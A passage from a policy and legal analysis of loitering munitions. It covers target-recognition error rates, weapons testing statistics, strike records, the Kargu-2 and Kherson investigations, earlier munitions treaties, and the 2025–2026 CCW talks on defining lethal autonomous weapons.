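| One target, 50 civilian vehicles, each mistaken 0.2% of the time | 86% | 5% | 9% |
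| No target, 50 civilian vehicles | – | 64% | 36% |
| No target, 5 civilian vehicles | – | 10% | 90% |
| One target, 50 civilian vehicles, real target always ranked first if recognised | 90% | 6% | 4% |

Cutting the number of civilian vehicles to a tenth reduces the risk about as much as cutting the error rate to a tenth. A planner may be able to reduce the number of vehicles by drawing a smaller box or choosing a quieter hour, but reducing the error rate requires better software. The risk in the table is highest when the real target has already left the box. If the munition then searches the same 50 vehicles twice, and the software's errors on the second pass are independent of those on the first, the probability of hitting a civilian vehicle rises from 64 to 87 percent. A time limit that allows only one pass prevents this increase.

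The last row assumes that the munition surveys the whole box before choosing a target, roughly as the ALMA drone did before its attack. The survey reduces the risk from 40 percent to 6 percent if the software always ranks a recognised target above the false matches. If the ranking is no better than chance, the survey does not reduce the risk, because picking a match at random is equivalent to striking the first match in a random order.

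All these figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that misidentifying one vehicle doesn't make the software more likely to misidentify the next. Real errors tend to cluster. If the box contains 20 tractors of the same model, software that misidentifies one will probably misidentify others, and fog can affect every image at once.

In an extreme case, the software might mistake every civilian vehicle for the target on 2 percent of days and none on other days. The average error rate per vehicle would still be 2 percent. But a single launch on a random day would hit a civilian vehicle only about 2 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent under independence. On a bad day, 98 percent of launches would hit one. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the risk of a single launch while obscuring the danger that 20 munitions sent together could nearly all hit civilian vehicles.

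### What a commander has to foresee

IHL requires attackers to anticipate the effects of a weapon and keep them within legal limits. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective, and attacks using methods or means of combat whose effects attackers cannot limit as the protocol requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Kayser and Pletsch, says the user must be "reasonably certain upon launching the attack that it will comply with IHL".

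The law sets no percentage for reasonable certainty. A known 40 percent chance of striking a civilian vehicle would be very hard to reconcile with that standard. A 5 percent chance is more difficult to judge, and the importance of the target doesn't settle the question. If the software mistakes a family car for a missile launcher, the car is the object of the attack, not incidental damage. The commander therefore has to answer for the duty to verify targets before any weighing of incidental harm against military advantage.

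Without a communications link, the commander has to check before launch what is in the search area and how the software performs on such objects. Older autonomous weapons made these checks easier. Kayser and Pletsch explain that air defence guns such as the Goalkeeper raised fewer legal concerns because they stay in one place, have a simple target profile and operate beside their crew. Of these advantages, the Harpy has only a fairly simple target profile, and a searching munition that recognises vehicles by camera has none.

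Kayser and Pletsch want users to understand what triggers the weapon, know the place where it will operate, and be able to limit its targets, area and duration. They also see a benefit in weapons that make the user enter limits for every mission rather than choose from a few stored modes, because entering the limits forces the user to think about that particular attack.

### Whether choosing the limits is human control

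Defenders of advance limits can argue that choosing them is a form of human control. The commander decides on the kind of target, the area and the period, as in many ordinary attacks. An artillery commander who orders fire on a line of trees doesn't know which soldiers are under them. If everything in the area that could match the target profile is an enemy vehicle, it may make no legal difference which one the munition hits.

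The main objection is that the commander approves a category of target without judging the specific target. Kayser and Pletsch note that because a sensor reading triggers the strike, the user doesn't know exactly where, when or against what the weapon will apply force. A tank may be a lawful target on an empty road but not outside a school when lessons end. Nobody who could recognise the difference sees the tank before the munition hits it. The artillery commander at least chose those trees, presumably because there was evidence of soldiers there.

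Kayser and Pletsch propose narrowing the limits until the user can predict the effects, rather than concluding that this uncertainty rules out every such weapon. Defenders can accept that standard and reply that a commander doesn't need to know which object the munition will strike, as long as it would be lawful to strike any object that could trigger it. A munition that searches for naval radars over a closed stretch of sea might meet this condition, but one that searches for trucks over a suburb would not, even with an accurate geofence and a reliable timer.

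The reply works, but it depends more on the commander's knowledge than on the limits themselves. In the example, the same limits lead to a 5 percent or a 40 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, depending on how many such vehicles are in the box. A commander who draws the box without counting them is guessing at the risk. Advance limits are therefore a form of control when the commander knows what the box contains and has good evidence of the software's error rate there, and the control weakens as the flight gets longer.

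Sauer (2021) argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits, and that there should therefore be a binding duty to keep meaningful human control. One commander cannot control some of those risks by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. For example, autonomous weapons on both sides could react to each other so fast that each side feels pressure to attack first, a risk Sauer credits Jürgen Altmann with first describing.

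Kayser and Pletsch also expect the user to be able to explain an attack afterwards, which advance limits alone don't make possible. The 90 percent and 2 percent figures have to come from tests or from examining what earlier munitions hit, because a commander can't get them from a map.

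## Testing, records and investigations

A commander who launches a searching munition relies on testers' figures for how often it finds its target and how often it attacks the wrong thing. A full test destroys the munition, so testers have to fire some and draw conclusions about the rest. Strikes are also hard to investigate, because the explosion destroys most of the evidence of what the munition detected and why its software selected the object it attacked.

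### Firing a sample

Factories make munitions in batches, from the same parts on the same production line. An army can pick some at random from each batch, fire them with live warheads, and accept or reject the rest based on the results. Armies have long checked shells this way. These tests find production faults such as weak batteries or badly assembled fuzes, but a small sample can easily miss them. If 50 munitions in a batch of 1,000 are defective and the army fires 20, there is about a 35 percent chance that all 20 work.

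Much of the testing doesn't have to destroy the munition. Testers can replace the explosive with ballast of the same weight and let the munition search, select a target and start its dive. If it can pull out and land by parachute, it can fly again the next day. Testers can also mount the seeker on a reusable aircraft and fly it over parked vehicles for hours. The ALMA drone similarly carried software meant for a loitering munition. The last second or two before impact is the hardest part to test this way, because an aircraft that has to survive can't fly that part of the dive.

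Simulation is even cheaper. Testers feed recorded or computer-generated images to the software and can run thousands of encounters overnight, including ones that would be hard to stage, such as an ambulance stopping beside a tank. But simulated fog may be easier to see through than real fog. Testers can check for this by simulating flights they have already made and comparing the results.

### 299 trials without a failure

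If a weapon fails in 1 percent of trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This first falls below 5 percent at 299 trials, where it is 4.95 percent. A tester who sees 299 successes and no failures can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 percent. This means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would pass such a test less than one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that this particular weapon's failure rate is below 1 percent.

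The table gives the number of trials for other failure rates and the total cost of the munitions if every trial destroys one. A cheap FPV drone is priced at $400 and a Switchblade at $50,000.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost at $400 each | Cost at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | $23,600 | $2.95 million |
| Below 2% | 149 | $59,600 | $7.45 million |
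| Below 1% | 299 | $119,600 | $14.95 million |
| Below 0.2% | 1,497 | $598,800 | $74.85 million |

Cheap weapons are easier to test thoroughly, although the army also has to pay for crews, targets and range time. Thorough testing may not be feasible for an expensive munition bought in small batches. To show that fewer than 10 munitions in a batch of 1,000 are defective, an army would have to fire about 260 of them without a failure.

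The test is also hard to pass. A weapon with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half of what the army allows, would have about a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If the rules allow one failure, the army needs 473 trials instead of 299. Testers who see a failure in trial 280 will be tempted to blame the range equipment and exclude the result, so they need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure.

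"Failure" can mean that the warhead doesn't explode, that the munition ignores an abort command, or that it attacks the wrong object, such as a tractor. A type of munition may detonate correctly in 299 tests and still be poor at recognising vehicles. The natural unit for testing recognition is an encounter with one object. If a seeker flies over 50 civilian vehicles per flight, 30 flights would give 1,500 encounters, just enough to support the 0.2 percent error rate used in the earlier search-box example. But if every flight passes over the same 50 parked cars, the results provide much less evidence than 1,500 independent encounters, because software that recognises a car correctly once will probably do so again.

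The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. After 299 successes over a dry range in July, an army knows little about how the weapon performs in snow, and it would need another 299 trials in snow to make the same claim. It can never fully test the enemy's response. Enemy soldiers who learn what the software looks for will disguise tanks as lorries or park decoys beside a bus station, and the failure rate measured on the range may then be badly out of date.

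### Retesting after a software update

Every copy of a program has the same faults, so firing munitions from later batches mostly repeats an earlier test of the software. After an update, the 299 successes are results for an old version that will not be used again.

No army could repeat hundreds of flights for every update, particularly if developers issue several in a day, as Scaleout's chief executive has suggested. A workable compromise is for testers to keep the images from all earlier trials, run the new version on them, and look for objects that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They can then use a few flights to check that the program works on the real aircraft. Testers need to keep some of the stored images out of training, because software trained on all of them could score well on those images without being any better elsewhere.

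The amount of retesting needed depends on the change. A new map display for the operator hardly affects target recognition, while retraining the recognition model could change any of its outputs.

Crews also have to know that the munition contains the software version that passed testing. A faulty software load spoiled the first Golden Horde test. Before launch, a crew can check the version in seconds by comparing the installed program's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, with that of the tested version.

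### What the explosion destroys

While a munition searches, its memory may hold camera images, its estimated position, and the software's scores for each object, including the objects it rejected. Unless the munition transmits this data, the explosion usually destroys it. The data on rejected objects can help an investigator work out why the munition struck the wrong target. If the software gave a bus a score of 0.81 and the tank beside it 0.80, a small change in either score could have changed the target. If the software never detected the tank, the investigator would need to look for a different fault.

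More records survive on the ground than in the weapon. The crew may still have the mission file, with the target profile, search area and time limit, and a launch log with the time, serial number and software version. If there was a data link, the ground station may have recorded video until the link failed. Engineers who have both the software and the pictures can rerun the program and should get nearly the same scores. If they have only the software, they can show how it tends to behave, but not what it did on that flight.

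Wreckage is most useful for tracing where a weapon came from. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined a Shahed-136 ten days after Ukrainian forces recovered it on 22 April 2023. Its *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023) reports that a voltage converter inside carried its manufacturer's marking. In July 2023, the organisation also documented the remnants of two Geran-2s, the Russian version of the same drone. Damien Spleeters, one of its investigators, says in The Record's *Ukraine's drone whisperers* that a recovered weapon can reveal who has had it and how it was used.

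The electronics also show what a weapon could do. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Shahed that carried an infrared camera and an Nvidia minicomputer. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025), the computer can select targets automatically by comparing camera images with preloaded models. With this equipment, it is unclear whether the drone still counts as a weapon whose target a person has fixed in advance. But the equipment doesn't prove that the software selected a target on any given flight.

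A missing part can be stronger evidence, because nobody could have steered a drone that has no receiver. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and that civilians were among the casualties. It relies partly on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us, which found none of the communication components an operator would need to control them.

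UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* gives a different account, in which operators can take manual control through a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. The two accounts may describe different versions of the drone. If only some V2Us carry the SIM card, investigators can't tell from the model's name whether a person controlled a strike and would have to examine the wreck of that particular drone. UNITED24 Media also lists a solid-state drive, which could hold target models or flight data if it survives. But intact electronics usually come from drones that crashed or that defenders brought down, while the drones that hit something, which investigators most need to examine, leave the least behind.

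### Sending or storing a decision record

Designers could have the munition make a short record of each decision to attack, and either transmit it or store it in something that survives the attack. Suppose the record contains one kilobyte of text, giving the time, the position, the software version and the scores of the leading candidates, plus a 50-kilobyte picture of the selected target. Sending it would take about four seconds over a slow link of 100 kilobits per second. At 10 kilobits per second, the whole record would take 41 seconds, but the text alone would take less than one. Continuous video at two megabits per second over the Harpy's 2.7-hour flight would come to about 2.4 gigabytes, almost 50,000 times the size of the record.

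Militaries object that any transmission has risks. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* lists several reasons armed forces want weapons that need no link: the enemy can disrupt or capture the link, the signal may give away the weapon's position, and commands arrive late. These objections are much weaker for a decision record than for remote control. A munition that only transmits has no receiver through which an enemy could send false commands. It can stay silent during the search and send its record as it begins the attack, when the defenders have only seconds to react. The record may also get through when a command wouldn't, because a jammer near the target may be too far from the launching unit to drown out the signal there.

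Transmission still has some drawbacks. Twenty munitions that attack together may interfere with one another's signals, and hills or the curve of the earth can block a transmission from a low-flying drone. Defenders who detect one munition's signal may also guess that others are nearby.

Storing the record on board avoids having to transmit it but creates other problems. The memory has to survive an explosion a few centimetres away, or the munition has to drop it in a capsule before the dive. On a munition weighing 2.5 kilograms, a 100-gram recorder takes up 4 percent of the total weight, which could otherwise go to the battery or warhead. Behind enemy lines, the enemy will usually be the one to find the recorder. Encryption can keep the contents secret, because the munition needs to carry only the key that encrypts the record and not the one that decrypts it. But the enemy can still keep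 or destroy the recorder.

Records kept on the ground cost the least because they add nothing to the aircraft. A unit can save the mission file, the operating mode, the names of the people who approved the launch and their estimate of how many civilians were in the area. A unit under suspicion might edit its own files, so it could send digital fingerprints of them to a separate office before each launch. A file edited later would no longer match its fingerprint. If the office also has a list of serial numbers, it will notice if a munition is missing from the store but has no launch file.

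The technical case for keeping some record is strong. The case for including the picture is less clear when bandwidth is scarce, but without it, investigators could see that the software scored an object at 0.93 as a "command vehicle" and still not know whether it was one.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 shows what happens when outsiders have none of these records. In March 2020, forces allied with the Libyan government in Tripoli drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel gave the Kargu-2 as an example and said the systems "were programmed to attack" without needing a data link to an operator. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for students of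 international humanitarian law, reprints the passage and some of the reaction to it.

The panel's wording is less definite than newspaper accounts, which took it as the first report of a machine hunting people by itself. The "or" leaves unclear which weapon carried out which attack. "Programmed to attack" without a data connection describes how someone had set up the munitions, but an operator might still have been watching them. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel didn't say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. Jack McDonald of King's College London, in an article that Rešlová reprints, adds that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

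The manufacturer, STM, denied the story. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. A spokesperson called the panel's information "speculative, unverified". But in a 2018 promotional video, which Bode and Watts describe, STM had called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" and shown it detecting and striking a parked pick-up truck. After the panel's report, the company dropped the word "autonomous" from that description and described the aircraft's autonomy as limited to navigation. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only the wording, not the technology.

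STM's old advertising damages its credibility, but it is poor evidence of what happened in Libya, partly because companies exaggerate. The same video also offered the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", and a weapon that flies to coordinates entered by a person isn't selecting its own target. Güleryüz said that the software could tell people, animals and vehicles apart, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the weapon could then attack without an operator's command.

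Even if everyone agreed that the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously, nobody outside the unit would know whether it had. The security analyst Zachary Kallenborn, whom Rešlová also cites, said that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Witnesses could not tell the difference, so investigators would need the launch log, testimony from the crew, or a recording of radio signals. A signal from the operator just before impact would suggest manual control, but silence could also mean that jamming had cut the link.

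The same uncertainty will arise with other models. Wahid Nawabi, AeroVironment's chief executive, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today" (Bode and Watts, 2023, *Loitering munitions*).

### Video evidence from Kherson

UN investigators had far more evidence in Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian positions. From July 2024, Russian drone operators attacked pedestrians, cyclists, buses and ambulances there. *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 people, more than 300 videos and over 600 text posts. The investigators worked out exactly where the events in 124 of the videos took place. They also found some of the people in the footage, or witnesses to the attacks, and collected death certificates and medical reports.

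Most of the footage came from Russian Telegram channels linked to the drone units, and the commission concluded that it could only have come from the attacking drones' feeds. It was unusually good evidence of intent because it showed roughly what the operator saw, whereas prosecutors normally have to infer what an attacker knew. In one case, a 23-year-old woman cycling from the settlement of Antonivka noticed a drone following her before it dropped an explosive and injured her leg. A Telegram channel posted the video and boasted that it showed a precise "elimination".

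Most of these drones were commercial models that dropped explosives and could return for another flight. The attackers used single-use drones only occasionally, but those also had cameras and sent their pictures to the operator before exploding. For this purpose, the live video feed mattered more than whether the aircraft survived.

By October 2025, a further report from the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) covered more than 300 kilometres of the river front and drew on over 500 videos, 247 of them geolocated. Some showed single-use drones hitting houses while observer drones filmed the fires. The commission identified several drone units, their operators and their commanders, and found that the live cameras left "no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators". Censor.NET's *Investigation completed into 10 Russian military personnel involved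 in drone attacks* reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have since indicted ten members of one Russian regiment over attacks in 2025, some with fibre-optic FPV drones. These are only accusations, but nobody has been indicted over the strikes in Libya.

Live control of the drones used in the Kherson attacks left proof of who was in view and how long the operator had to reconsider, though it didn't make the attacks lawful. In August 2026, Russian channels celebrated another "elimination" of enemy forces until independent monitors realised that the FPV footage showed a young civilian. According to Bellini's *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (2026), the pilot had 15 seconds to look at the target.

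Footage filmed from outside a drone proves less about the operator's intent than footage from the drone's own camera. Reuters' *Ukraine accuses Russia of war crime* (2026) describes a video, released by Ukrainian police, of a drone chasing a street vendor around a van in Kherson and exploding. Reuters matched the location to satellite images but could not independently confirm the date. The chase suggests that someone was steering the drone, but the video does not show the operator's view.

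This evidence also reached investigators largely because the attackers' supporters wanted an audience. A unit that kept its recordings private would have been much harder to investigate. The commission could not complete its inquiry into alleged Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in Russian-held areas, where recordings may well exist too, because it had no access to the territory, feared for witnesses' safety and got no answers from Russia.

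### The duty to investigate

States have a legal duty to investigate suspected war crimes. The Geneva Conventions require them to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected civilians, and to bring them before a court. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent violations by their forces and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. In its study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross says states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces or on their territory.

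An investigation starts only when something raises suspicion, whereas damage assessment routinely follows a strike. This leaves a gap for munitions that search for targets without a communications link to their operators. If such a munition hits a bus behind enemy lines, the force that launched it may never hear about it, or may hear only from the enemy and dismiss the report as propaganda. The duty to investigate then does little for the passengers, even though the force has not necessarily breached it.

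No treaty rule plainly requires a munition to carry a recorder, and a commander might point out that artillery shells don't record anything. But this doesn't excuse a force that deletes mission files it already has, especially after someone has complained. It is also a weak reason for not keeping those files when a force could do so at almost no cost, because a state that must investigate its own forces needs some means of doing so.

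A failure to investigate attacks can be evidence of state policy. The commission found no sign that Russian authorities had tried in ten months to stop the attacks in Kherson, and this was one of its reasons for concluding that the attacks were part of a state policy.

### Who is responsible when the data is gone

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that nobody can fairly be blamed when software selects the wrong target, because the commander didn't choose it, the programmer didn't know about it, and a machine can't be punished. Bode and Watts want states to keep machine learning out of the targeting functions of loitering munitions, partly because it may fundamentally change how far anyone can explain or account for a particular decision. The destruction of the weapon seems to make this worse, since even an imperfect explanation is lost with it.

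The opposing view is that a person launched the weapon and has to answer for that decision. WB Group, which makes the Warmate, says in its advertising that the operator "has full control and bears full responsibility". Some defenders also expect automation to improve accountability, because computers can record what soldiers forget or conceal. A single-use munition can improve accountability in this way only if it transmits the record before it explodes.

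If a searching munition hits a bus, investigators can often assign responsibility without knowing the munition's final scores or the software's reasons, because legal responsibility depends on what people knew and did. The commander may have drawn the search area across a bus route without checking the timetable, in which case the mission file would show the error. The crew may have loaded the wrong target profile, which the launch log would show. The manufacturer may have known that its software confused buses with missile launchers and hidden the test results, which would be in its own files.

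The critics have a stronger case when everybody acted carefully and the munition still hit a bus. War crimes generally require intent or at least some awareness of the risk, and a commander who relied on honest tests of a good weapon may have had neither. Several people may each have made a small mistake that falls short of a crime. Human crews also make innocent mistakes. In a 2013 report, which Rešlová reprints in part, UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns wrote that supporters of these weapons want to judge them against the people who would otherwise decide, which he called "not always a very high standard". A state can owe compensation for its forces' violations even when no individual is guilty of a crime, but somebody first has to show that there was a violation.

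The loss of the onboard data hinders investigators most when they don't know whether the software selected the target. An operator who deliberately steered a munition into a bus could blame the software, and a commander who let a munition search unsupervised could claim that an operator had approved the strike. A record of the operating mode and the last command received would expose either lie and would fit in a few hundred bytes.

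## Treaties on single-use weapons and the United Nations talks

Since 1907, states have agreed on rules for torpedoes, mines and cluster munitions, which nobody can call back after launch. These rules mostly limit how long the weapon stays dangerous. They do not require an attacker to control the weapon until impact or to check the result of each strike. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have reused some ideas from these rules.

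### Torpedoes, mines and submunitions

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907, on naval mines, also forbids navies "to use torpedoes which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark". A torpedo of that period ran in a straight line, and nobody could steer or stop it. If it missed and stayed afloat with a live warhead, a neutral merchant ship could run into it later. The rule requires a torpedo that misses to sink or disarm itself, but it does not protect a merchant ship that the torpedo hits on its initial run.

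The same convention allows unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". A modern equivalent would limit how long a munition may keep searching after it loses its data link. A Harpy could easily exceed a one-hour limit, though it is more selective than a drifting mine, which explodes against any hull.

The phrase about missing the mark doesn't fit homing weapons well, because a modern torpedo can turn around and search again after a miss. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare, instead requires torpedoes to sink or become harmless when they "have completed their run". That wording would also fit a loitering munition that breaks off a dive and resumes circling.

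Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), covers mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90 percent of scattered anti-personnel mines must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Forces must also record where they scattered the mines, and warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it.

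During those first 30 days, a child can still set off the mine just as a soldier can. Most states decided that a time limit was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether in the Ottawa treaty of 1997.

The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground and "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle. A munition circling overhead does not meet this definition, but a drone that lands beside a road and waits for its own sensor to detect a lorry arguably does, and would then need the timers.

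The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs, called submunitions. It exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is "designed to detect and engage a single target object", and has electronic mechanisms for both self-destruction and self-deactivation. The BONUS artillery shell, which carries two submunitions that search for targets, is exempt.

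States therefore accepted an uncontrolled search by an expendable weapon, provided that each submunition attacks one object and is unlikely to be left unexploded. The conditions limit area effects and leftover explosives, but not the sensor's error rate or the size of the search area. BONUS searches a small area for physical reasons, but a winged submunition could meet all five conditions and search a whole district.

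The convention can also apply to loitering munitions, depending on what carries them. A missile that releases eight loitering munitions of 2.5 kilograms each is a cluster munition, however good their sensors are, because they are too light for the exclusion. If an aircraft launches the same eight from under its wing, the convention probably does not apply, because its rule for dispensers attached to aircraft covers only bomblets that are not self-propelled. The result depends on whether the carrier is itself a munition, even though what happens to the small drones is the same in both cases. The United States, Russia and Ukraine have not joined the convention.

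### From the December draft to the September report

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 states parties. Its protocols regulate or ban particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

Under a 2023 decision cited in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), a Group of Governmental Experts was to use the latest round of talks to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This meant that states would discuss the content before deciding whether the instrument should be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on.

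The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is dated 18 December 2025, and states dropped several of its provisions before September 2026.

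Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists most of the losses but omits two. The restriction to military objects had been dropped by July, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). On 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacture and transfer, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

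| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By the adoption in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References removed |
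| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States must refrain if the weapon cannot comply with IHL | Paragraph removed |
| Permitted targets | Military objects | Restriction already absent in July |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned | Added by July, then removed |

In den Bosch's own summary describes the applicable law a little more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. The new phrase for the human role separates "human" from "control", which Human Rights Watch had advised against. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

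The paragraph on manufacture and transfer closely resembled part of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It would have let states keep weapons that cannot comply with IHL only for training and for developing countermeasures, and only in the smallest quantity necessary. In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties states already have.

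### A definition based on capability

The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that in September 2025 delegations had discussed wording that the ICRC suggested for the weapons' critical functions. If a weapon has to perform every listed function to qualify, each added function makes the definition narrower.

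The version that went forward for adoption uses "is capable of". On the last day of the session, In den Bosch stated for the record how the group understood the phrase. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose.

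On this reading, a munition with both manual and autonomous modes meets the definition whichever mode the crew uses. This avoids part of the difficulty with the Kargu-2 in Libya, because deciding whether the weapon is autonomous doesn't require proof of which mode was on. It still requires proof that the weapon can select targets, and a software update could quickly add or remove that ability.

A broad definition does not make every weapon it covers illegal. It also covers air defence systems with an automatic mode, which many states own and intend to keep. The December draft left room to exclude certain types of system later. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, recommended against narrowing the draft definition further.

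### One vehicle, a column or a class

Under the definition, a crew that sets a target profile has not chosen a target. In den Bosch explained that a weapon still meets the definition if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects in that class to attack. The text treats a "specific group of targets" differently. He defined this as a group that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. He proposed the word "specific" himself, and Nigeria supported it, according to a United Nations transcript. Without that word, a commander might have called all the tanks in a province a group.

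A munition sent to search an area for any tank of a given model is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though people set the target profile, the area and the time limit. An FPV drone that can only follow the truck its operator marked is not one, because a person selected the truck.

A munition that can search by itself is harder to classify when its crew sends it at a chosen truck. The crew has made the targeting decision for that attack, which favours leaving the munition out of the definition. But In den Bosch said that "is capable of" governs the whole definition, which favours including it. The second reading is more convincing for software like Scaleout's, because it can switch to a higher-ranking object during the flight, making the crew's choice of truck only provisional.

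One case can turn into the other while the munitions are in flight. Suppose a reconnaissance crew sees a column of ten tanks at a crossroads, and a unit 30 kilometres away launches munitions that fly at 100 kilometres per hour. The flight takes 18 minutes, in which tanks driving at 30 kilometres per hour could travel nine kilometres. People chose those ten tanks, but the munitions recognise only a type of tank. If the column has left and a different one has arrived, the munitions will attack the new one.

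Delegations discussed wording about the "moment of engagement", which might have dealt with this problem. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that it matters who determines the target, not when the weapon carries out the decision. The objection works for a parked missile launcher but is weaker for moving vehicles, because the longer the munition flies, the less the crew's decision determines what it hits.

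Attacks outside the definition must still comply with international humanitarian law, so the crew that picked the ten tanks must consider who else might be at the crossroads 18 minutes later.

### Counting engagements

To keep people in control, the December draft recommends that states limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements in a system's autonomous operation. It also recommends that states ensure that a responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters.

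The July 2026 draft still contained the limits on scale, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The adopted report specifies how people exercise control, according to In den Bosch's summary, but the summary does not list the measures. The draft wording shows how such measures would work for single-use weapons, but it is not an agreed text.

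A single-use munition can engage only once, so it automatically meets any limit on the number of engagements. A reusable drone with 20 missiles would need software that stops after the permitted number and waits for a person. But if 20 single-use munitions were launched together, each could meet a limit of one engagement while the group carried out 20 attacks.

The draft's definition makes engagements per system harder to count, because a system can be a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons". Twenty munitions that share data and divide targets among themselves, as the Golden Horde bombs did, could count as one system with 20 engagements, while 20 that never communicate would count as 20 systems with one engagement each. A unit could then comply with a limit on engagements per system by cutting the links between its munitions, without reducing the risk to anyone.

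The draft is better read in light of its reference to limiting "the scale of the operation", which would mean that a commander counts engagements across the whole salvo. The most useful number would be how many attacks can take place before someone examines a result.

The draft's rule on mission parameters mentions real-time machine learning. A single-use munition has little chance to learn from its attacks, since the first one destroys it. Engineers are more likely to change its software between flights, by retraining it on data from earlier missions. Another part of the draft covers this by recommending a legal review of modifications that significantly affect how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

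### Deactivation or self-destruction

Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "or", a munition with no receiver, which nobody could switch off, would satisfy this provision if it destroyed itself at the end of its search.

A deactivation command can protect people near a munition's current target, while a time limit protects people who might encounter the munition later, as the torpedo and mine rules do. Suppose that a munition has a 30-minute limit, and that after ten minutes it is about to attack a tank with an ambulance beside it. A deactivation command could prevent the strike, but the timer would not, because it would still have 20 minutes left.

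If the draft required both, a munition without a working link could not comply. Defenders of the "or" can reply that this would rule out weapons like the Harpy, whose target profile is already fairly safe, and would give an advantage to an enemy with jammers. That is a good reason to allow exceptions for some targets, but not to treat a timer as a substitute for an abort command near civilians.

### Whether the weapon comes back

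No provision in the December draft depends on whether a weapon survives its attack. A Harpy and a reusable drone with the same radar-hunting software would meet the same definition and face the same recommended measures. In den Bosch's explanation of capability does not depend on reuse either.

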